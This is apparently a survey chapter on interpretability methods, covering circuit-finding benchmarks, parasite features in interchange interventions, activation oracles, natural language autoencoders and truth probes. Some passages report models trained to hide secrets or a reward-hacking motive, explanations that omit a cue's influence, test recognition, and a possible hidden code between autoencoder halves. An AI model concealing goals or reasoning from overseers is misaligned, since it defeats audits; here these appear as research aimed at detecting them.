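MIB has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables, such as the carry in addition. The circuit tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

Testing every connection by patching would require a separate run of the model for each one. Most methods instead estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each activation would change the output. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between an activation's values on the two prompts gives an estimate for every connection at once. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

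Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and summarise it in two ways. CPR is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. CMD is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. Suppose three equally weighted sizes have faithfulness 0.5, 1.4 and 1.1. CPR is 1.0, but CMD is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.33, because the circuits do not behave like the model. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, and on one task the circuits found by EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.2.

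EAP-IG did best overall in the original tests. On indirect objects and arithmetic, its CMD was between 0.00 and 0.04 for every model, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Science questions were harder, and the best CMD for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.11 on the easy set and 0.18 on the hard set.

These numbers need careful interpretation because CMD gives most of its weight to large circuits. The benchmark tests no sizes between 50% and 100% of the model, so a method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets 0.75 instead of 1. A method whose circuits fail completely with up to 2% of the model's connections but work perfectly with 5% or more would get about 0.035. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a summary that gives more weight to small circuits.

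*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer progress on the benchmark. One team achieved especially good CMD scores by dropping connections whose effects changed sign between samples of prompts. Another got the best CPR scores by combining several methods. Arora and colleagues then reported better CMD than any of the original methods on three of the five tasks for Llama 3.1, and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues beat the published circuits of a later attribution method, MAttr, on CMD, net and the size of the damage from removing a circuit.

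Methods are getting better at finding a small part of a model that reproduces the model's preference between two answers, but a method can score well without anyone explaining what that part computes.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit so they could check the methods against it. One version of EAP-IG ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it 81% of the time. Exact patching of each connection did so only 28% of the time, worse than guessing. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also note that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together.

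The second track uses interchange interventions. These are average accuracies across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

| What researchers swap | Position of the right answer | A city's country | The carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| Selected single numbers | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Directions trained for the task | 77 | 58 | 54 |
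| Best entry in the 2025 shared task | 81 | 70 | 53 |

SAE features did worse than single numbers from the residual stream, which is surprising because there is no particular reason to expect those numbers to be meaningful individually. (Mueller and colleagues call them neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons of the earlier sections.) In each case, training selected the features or numbers that worked best for the variable, so this is a fairly direct comparison of the two as units for locating variables. Because the benchmark uses variables chosen in advance, it does not test whether SAEs are useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of.

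### Unfamiliar states and the subspace illusion

An intervention can put a model into a state that it never reaches on its own. If a head's output is always between 5 and 7, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers, and the model's output may change for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition is meant to rule this out. Grant and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless departures from normal activations, which only affect parts that the model doesn't use, from pernicious ones, which switch on normally inactive pathways.

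Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed how patching along a chosen direction can do this. In their illusion, the chosen direction lies between two others. Activations along the first differ between the two prompts, but the difference doesn't affect the rest of the model. The second direction is dormant: activations along it are the same for both prompts, but changing them would change the output. Patching along the chosen direction uses the difference along the first to change the activation along the second. The output changes as predicted, even though the model's normal computation used neither direction. The example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, with three activations and the direction (1, 1, 0), works the same way.

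Wu and colleagues replied that a direction is not wrong just because part of it has no effect. Suppose an early layer represents "plural" by adding 1 to two activations, and a later layer uses only the second. The model stores the variable along the direction (1, 1), but a rule against including unused activations would wrongly reject that direction.

The reply is convincing against such a rule, but not every successful patch is trustworthy. In the "plural" example, the second activation changes whenever an ordinary text has a plural noun, whereas in the illusion it changes only when a researcher intervenes. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by looking at how each part varies on ordinary texts and by patching the parts separately.

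### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interchange interventions are part of causal abstraction, which Méloux and colleagues used to match algorithms to small networks. Under this approach, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network always lead to the same output.

The corresponding part is rarely a single neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. They run the network on a base input and a source input, apply the map to both activations, and copy one coordinate from the source to the base. Then they reverse the map and let the network continue. The most common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the map so that these swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. DAS usually restricts the map to rotations, which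 turn the axes without stretching or bending the space. The "directions trained for the task" in the table above come from this method.

A much more flexible map can make the test almost meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, if each input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input from its activation, run the algorithm on it, and store the algorithm's variable in one coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map can choose an activation that makes the network give the desired answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% accuracy on a task about indirect objects in language models with random weights.

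This affects how we should read the improvements in the shared task. Arad and colleagues point out that a flexible non-linear map might find variables that are not in the model, and call for more controls. The less flexible of the two winning methods did about as well as the other on most tasks, which is somewhat reassuring.

Limiting the map to rotations or other linear functions makes the claim more informative, because many algorithms will then fail the test. But there is growing evidence that models represent some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Researchers therefore have to balance the risk of missing real variables against the risk of finding false ones.

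### Parasite features

Linear maps have a milder version of the same problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary English language model that has one extra neuron. The neuron is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and no later part of the model uses it. The model correctly continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". Yet an interchange intervention can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are".

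Suppose the activation has two numbers. The first is this gender neuron. The second controls the verb, which is plural above 1 and singular below −1. The man's sentence gives (−1, −2) and the woman's gives (1, −2). A linear map can define a coordinate that reads the first number but, when someone changes it, writes to both:

new activation = base + (source gender − base gender) × (1, 2)

Swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence gives (−1, −2) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 2), so the model now outputs "are". Swapping in the value from another sentence about a man changes nothing. The researcher has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

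They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this when the inputs fall into two tight, well-separated groups and the model has a suitable steering direction. In the example, the multiplier doesn't have to be 2. It must be above 1.5 to push the verb from −2 to above 1 when the gender differs by 2, but small enough not to exaggerate differences within a group. If the first number varied by up to 0.2 among sentences about men, a multiplier above 5 could move the second number by more than 1, enough to take a singular verb out of its range. In that case, the false feature passes with any multiplier between 1.5 and 5. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

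They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a map that rotates the whole activation and then allows any invertible linear change to just two coordinates, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, the map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used it to find a feature that seemed to carry the one in addition problems. Rotations had not found such a feature. Mueller and colleagues had reported at most 65% accuracy for the carry in any layer, and wrote that beating their baselines would take genuine progress.

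Several results suggest that the carry feature is a parasite:

- **Other numbers work too.** Changing the carry should change the answer by 10. But the same kind of map could make it change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A model that carries the one has no reason to use the carry to add 7.
- **The directions don't match.** The researchers moved the activation to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For a real grammatical feature, which makes plural subjects take plural verbs, the two directions could line up.
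- **The model hardly needs it.** Removing the two dimensions reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.

The first result seems the most convincing, because it shows what the method can do when there is nothing to find. The third is weaker because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, another part of the model could be compensating for the loss. None of the three results rules out a carry variable elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a non-linear form.

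In another test, the researchers trained the map to link a review's topic to its sentiment, with entertainment as "positive" and food as "negative". Swapping the value for "breakfast" into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" should then make the model more likely to call the review negative. On average, such swaps in new sentences made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other label.

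These features are harder to catch than Makelov and colleagues' illusion because neither direction has to be dormant or ignored. The model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and the steering direction to choose between "is" and "are", but the supposed connection between the two directions is false. Wu and colleagues' defence does not help here, because a competent model has no reason to connect a subject's gender to the number of a verb.

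A researcher would never propose the gender feature, so finding it does no harm. Plausible features such as the carry are the danger, because high accuracy confirms what people already expected. It is unclear how often this has happened in published work. The best protection is probably to run the same search for an algorithm that the model certainly does not use, and on a network with random weights. If these searches also succeed, the original result means little. It also helps to choose the type of map in advance, test it on new inputs, and check that ordinary activations already vary along the direction that steers the output.

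### Removing the variable's identity

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a more general rule. Every favourable result needs a control that goes through the same procedure but carries no information about the variable in question. Only the amount by which the result exceeds the control counts as evidence.

Eftekharizadeh studied how models explain their own answers by giving them multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models were asked why they had chosen it, their explanations mentioned the expert only 0.4% to 6.4% of the time. The text of an explanation can't show whether the model ignores the cue while explaining or uses it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for the cue's influence inside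 the model in three ways.

| Favourable result | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A few components seem to carry most of the cue's effect | Random components of the same type from the same layers | The chosen ones had 1.85 times the effect, below the required 2 |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes it by 0.194 | Copying them from a run with a different cue | The change was 0.189 |
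| A direction predicts the cue almost perfectly, and removing it affects the explanation | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels | It reproduced 61–76% of the effect |

In the second row, the clearest example, patching changed the explanation, but almost any patch would have done so, whichever cue it came from.

The third row comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest effect of this kind. That effect was 0.0028, on a scale where 1 is the change produced by replacing the cue. To pass, the effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control had to reproduce clearly less than half of it. The scrambled labels exposed the problem by showing how much of the effect came from the fitting procedure. A random direction with the typical geometry of the model's activations would not have exposed it, because the cue direction clearly beat that control. Scrambling the labels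 also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so it isn't a perfect control.

Eftekharizadeh also measured the size of each edit. Suppose the activation is (3, 0.5). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but removing the first changes the activation by 3, while removing the second changes it by 0.5. The first edit may have a bigger effect simply because it is six times as large. In the comparison with scrambled labels, the edits were about the same size, so edit size did not explain the result.

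A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed on one of the two kinds of edit, with an effect of 0.00047. But the real edits were about three times as large as those with scrambled labels and about twelve times as large as those with random directions. Eftekharizadeh reports a pass because the rules were fixed in advance, and says the difference in size prevents a clear causal interpretation. In all of these tests, changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the model's answer, so an effect could come from the agreement rather than from the option the expert named.

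Despite these failures, models may still use the cue when they explain themselves. The edits in the third test changed one direction at one token in an early layer, and the model could still read the sentence about the expert in the prompt. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the influence is "not established".

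## Tools that turn internal activity directly into words

A text readout converts an activation straight into words, whereas researchers using a sparse autoencoder first find a feature and then work out what to call it. The three main families of text readout are lenses, which list words that the model is likely to output; activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation; and natural language autoencoders, which write a short description of one. Because anyone can read the results, these tools are convenient for auditing a model before release, but their mistakes are also easy to believe.

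### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The last step of a transformer turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this step to the stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well near the end of the model, because each layer only adds to the stream and most of the additions have already happened. At earlier layers, the logit lens often gives nonsense, because the model may represent the same concept along a different direction there.

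Anthropic researchers proposed a correction in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final stream. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number of the earlier stream. The researchers average the tables over 1,000 prompts, and include effects on later tokens as well as the current one:

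J = average of (change in final stream at token t′ / change in stream at token t), for all t′ from t onwards

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is the matrix that gives each token its score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J leaves h unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

For example, suppose a stream has only two numbers. The final step reads "piano" from the first and "soccer" from the second. But the middle layers store "soccer" in the first number, and later layers swap the two. For the middle activation (1, 0), the logit lens gives "piano". The J-lens applies the swap, which produces (0, 1), and gives "soccer".

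Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to output from what it does in one particular text, but it can also hide effects that cancel out across contexts. If a direction raises the score of "bank" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero and the lens does not detect it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the method favours directions whose effects grow or persist and are consistent across tokens and contexts.

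When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the readout's top words partway through the word "crookedly" went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successive layers. In the last few layers, they switched to the rest of "crookedly". An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer. The researchers found that it tends to skip intermediate steps like "nine" and go straight to the answer.

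They also tested whether these directions affect what the model reports. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The J-lens picks directions for their effect on output words, which makes this result less surprising.

A better test split the model's representation of each concept into two parts. One was a combination of 16 J-lens directions, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. The other was everything else. With both parts rescaled to the same size, swapping the J-lens part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. This is good evidence that the J-lens finds directions the model uses to report a concept. It doesn't show that the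 other 93% is unimportant for anything else. (The paper borrows "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness, but takes no position on whether models have experiences.)

Barez and colleagues point out that the J-lens works mainly with single tokens and only in a certain range of layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's readouts are mostly noise. A list of words is also ambiguous. If "fake" appears while a model processes an email, the model might have classified the email as fraudulent or the whole situation as a test, or the word might come from the subject of the email.

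### Activation oracles

An activation oracle can answer a more specific question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to take another model's activations as part of its input:

1. Run the target model on a text and record some activations.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
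3. Near the start of the oracle, add each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder: h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖. The rescaling makes the added part as long as h.

The training set had about a million examples. They included questions about instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

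Karvonen and colleagues also tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but would never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Neither task resembled the oracle's training. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, it did worse than a simple trick that uses no activations, such as having the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is".

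Oracles also tend to give an answer whether or not they have a good basis for one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating how far to trust those answers. For free-text answers, the best was to ask the same question twenty times and see how often the answers agreed. This should help detect random guesses, though it could miss a mistake that the oracle makes consistently.

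### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the questions about a model that matter most. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The training minimises the reconstruction error:

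L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the share is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the target model, which was never trained to describe activations. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then made the verbaliser more likely to write texts that led to good reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The final versions for three Claude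 models explained 60–80%.

The descriptions have helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

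They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests, counting a transcript if the description of any of 50 random tokens suggested that it did. More than 5% of transcripts counted on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted, but both were about designing tests.

An autoencoder has one clear advantage over an oracle, which is that leading questions don't influence its output. If researchers ask an oracle whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle might output "yes" because the question suggests it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to about 10%.

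They are also fairly open about the problems:

- The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and this did not improve with training. One description of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred at several tokens.
- The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. There is no way to tell which part of the activation led to which claim.
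- A model may represent some things in a form that the verbaliser cannot put into words.
- Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important with another method. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a reward for accuracy in a short final phase of training. Using the reward throughout training mostly just made the descriptions vaguer.

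### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, states that an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is the wrong test, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the model does with it.

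They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second is that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Suppose that part alone gives an error of 0.20. Adding the second might reduce the error to 0.19, but so might adding a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, so we can't use it to tell which purpose is real.

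Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstructor is somewhat sensitive to truth, since deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, and Šekrst and Geld think that closeness to the subject explains both results. More importantly, all of these claims were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it.

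There is more direct evidence that descriptions can become less useful even as performance on the training objective improves. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer maths problems immediately, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method of solving them. The descriptions did so more often over the first 100 steps of training, and then less often, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The same happened with information about when a passage was written.

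In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the distinction on one open autoencoder. The reconstructor turned several descriptions back into activations, and Denamganaï checked which came closest to the real one. The right description came closer than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when another language model altered a single claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", the original came closer only 60.2% of the time. This test had 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result could be due to chance.

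I would be cautious about that second figure for another reason.

The test treats the original description as true, but these descriptions often contain false claims. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" doesn't make the description any worse, and such cases push the result towards 50%. The test also covers only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation.

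Šekrst and Geld also raise the possibility that the two models could develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode, because the objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. Something like this happened in early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Without the initial training on summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

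The finished versions show little sign of a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. In Denamganaï's test, rewording a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with one from another conversation.

Copying the original text may be a more realistic shortcut, because the reconstructor consists of the target model's own early layers and can recompute much of an activation from a quotation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

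### Predictions confirmed by intervention

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that editing a description can change the model's behavior in the way the edit suggests. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

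This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when steered with a random direction, even though the edit did not tell it to.

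Šekrst and Geld accept that these words pick out something with a causal effect, but note that the evidence for this comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. The added direction might also work like a new instruction that even numbers earn a penalty, in which case its effect would not show that the original activation encoded a belief about rewards. One could test this by making the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If the resulting direction works just as well, the experiment provides little evidence about the original activation. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

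So the reply justifies using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which is mostly how the developers already use them, but it doesn't justify the score. Šekrst and Geld suggest making the check routine. Researchers would edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they would mark the claim as unverified. Otherwise, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

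This proposal also weakens their own objection that independent checks are unavailable where people most need them, such as for hidden goals. Researchers can test a prediction about a model's behaviour without knowing its true goal. Some claims would still be hard to tell apart, though. A state that represents "this is a test" and one that represents "this prompt looks artificial" could respond to the same interventions in the same way.

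### Comparing a readout with the prompt

A readout may also be accurate without revealing anything new. If a prompt mentions the United States and an oracle reports that the currency is the dollar, the oracle may have detected only the country and filled in the currency itself.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. It used two forerunners of activation oracles: LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model that hasn't been trained for this. The baseline was the same language model, given the prompt but no activations.

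| Average accuracy | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

They also trained a model to recover the prompt from Llama's activations. Answering from the recovered prompt also gave an average of 0.64. This result gives no reason to think that LatentQA does more than recover the prompt, though it doesn't prove that LatentQA works that way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names the same problem as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

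Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably also do well on all of their standard evaluations. They use these evaluations to compare versions of the autoencoder, not to show that it works better than reading the text.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model contains but does not output. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, its guesses were better when they gave it descriptions of its own activations instead of the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either.

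The descriptions seem to bring out information that Qwen doesn't give when asked, and a stronger model's success doesn't refute that. But an auditor who only wants to know the writer's native language should give the text to the stronger model. Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment on predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a baseline that used only the transcript.

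### Planted facts

To rule out the prompt as a source, researchers can train a fact into a model and then leave it out of the prompt. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people that included details such as each person's favourite food. They then gave the model a person's name and asked the readout for the details.

LatentQA identified the person's country 72% of the time when the details fitted stereotypes about the name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details between people. When the researchers invented the countries, foods and other details, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the facts.

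Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the describing model instead of the target. LatentQA then gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the matches were due to chance. The rest can't have come from the target's knowledge, because the target had never learned the facts.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their broader training. Accuracy on open models rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they must have got some of the answers from the activations. But the open models could answer more than 80% of the questions when asked directly, so their oracles failed to recover most of the information.

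Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more dramatic success with a version of Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it on text about a made-up Oxford study of flaws in the models that score an AI's answers during training, then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. The descriptions of Haiku's internal activity sometimes named the study, and automated auditors that used them could find the hidden motive without access to Haiku's training data.

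That is useful for an audit, but it is weaker evidence about the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the same misleading model, so it had also learned about the study and could have mentioned it from its own knowledge, as in the reversed test by Li and colleagues. A verbaliser trained on the original Haiku 3.5 would make a cleaner test. This may be feasible, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an autoencoder can work on lightly retrained versions of its model without further training, although the reconstructions became noticeably worse for the largest model tested.

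## Whether a finding is new or a known concept under another name

A feature can have an accurate description and a real effect on the output whether or not anyone knew the concept before, so a claim of novelty needs its own evidence. Suppose a language model reads hospital notes, and researchers find a feature that predicts which patients will get worse. It could be one of four things:

- **A surface cue:** The feature responds to the words "intensive care", not to how ill the patient is.
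- **A known concept under another name:** It tracks the patient's age, which doctors already consider.
- **A known concept used in an unexpected way:** It tracks the hour at which someone ordered a blood test. Doctors know the hour but don't treat it as a sign of illness.
- **A concept people did not have:** It tracks a pattern that no medical term covers, and doctors who learn to recognise the pattern make better predictions.

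### The search for a truth direction

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find out what a language model "knows" without relying on its answers, which may repeat popular mistakes, or on human labels, which may be wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), appeared in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022):

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations on both.
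2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, and rescale both groups. This makes it harder for a probe to simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe, without any correct answers, to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise this loss:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to have it.

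*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach an equally low loss. For example, if a probe outputs 1 and 0 for the two texts when the question has an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 when the number is odd, the loss is exactly zero. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth rather than some other property. The proof doesn't show that training would find a probe like the one in the example, or that a simple probe could compute whether the number of letters is even.

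They then tested what training finds in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler methods were good at predicting whether a review was positive. Then the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

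Another experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompts introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews correctly. In a third experiment, the prompts left out Alice's opinion of the text to be classified, but described her as someone who dislikes capitalism and so always misclassifies texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for company texts. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights.

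Farquhar and colleagues also warn against concluding that these probes found Alice's beliefs. In the second experiment, each text included Alice's opinion and a proposed answer, each of which was either "positive" or "negative". A probe that only detected whether the two words matched would give the same results.

Burns suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one for the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would all help a model predict text from the internet. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes an extra normalisation step to deal with distracting features. This may help with one like Alice's opinion, but someone would still have to show that the next most prominent property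 is what the model knows.

The prompts in these experiments were designed to distract, so the results don't show that CCS fails on ordinary text. But its success there is weak evidence that it detects truth, since the right answer may just be the most prominent difference between the texts. The consistency condition may also contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons (2023) that dropping the condition and taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most was 97–98% as effective in the original experiments.

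### A test of added value

A feature that passes such checks may still be a familiar concept with a new label. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, even though it was trained only on games against itself. Someone who finds a direction in such a network and calls it "latent pressure" should therefore check whether it is just a mixture of material (the value of each side's pieces), king safety and mobility.

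One way to check is to predict the feature's activation twice, first from the known variables alone and then from the known variables plus the proposed concept. Both predictions should be tested on positions that played no part in the fitting. Here are two invented results:

| Share of the feature's variance explained | Little new | Much new |
|---|---|---|
| Known variables | 82% | 55% |
| Known variables plus "latent pressure" | 84% | 84% |
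| Gain as a share of what was left to explain | 11% | 64% |

The last row is (new − old) / (100% − old). In the first case, "latent pressure" is mostly a new name for things that chess players already discuss. In the second, it captures something substantial that the known variables don't. Reporting only the final 84% would hide this difference.

The result depends on how the known variables enter the prediction. Suppose a feature is 1 when the king is exposed and the queen is under attack, and 0 otherwise. If the two conditions are independent and each holds half the time, a weighted sum of them explains only two-thirds of the feature's variance. Adding a concept for both conditions holding at once raises this to 100%, but that concept only combines two that chess players already know. A fair test should let the known variables interact before anyone proposes a new concept.

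Researchers also have to measure the proposed concept independently of the feature. If "latent pressure" means "whatever activates this feature", it will trivially explain everything the known variables left unexplained. A large gain shows only that the concept was missing from the list of known variables, which may have omitted something well known, such as pawn structure. A small gain could still matter if it comes from a few rare positions where the known variables fail badly.

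### Addition by trigonometry

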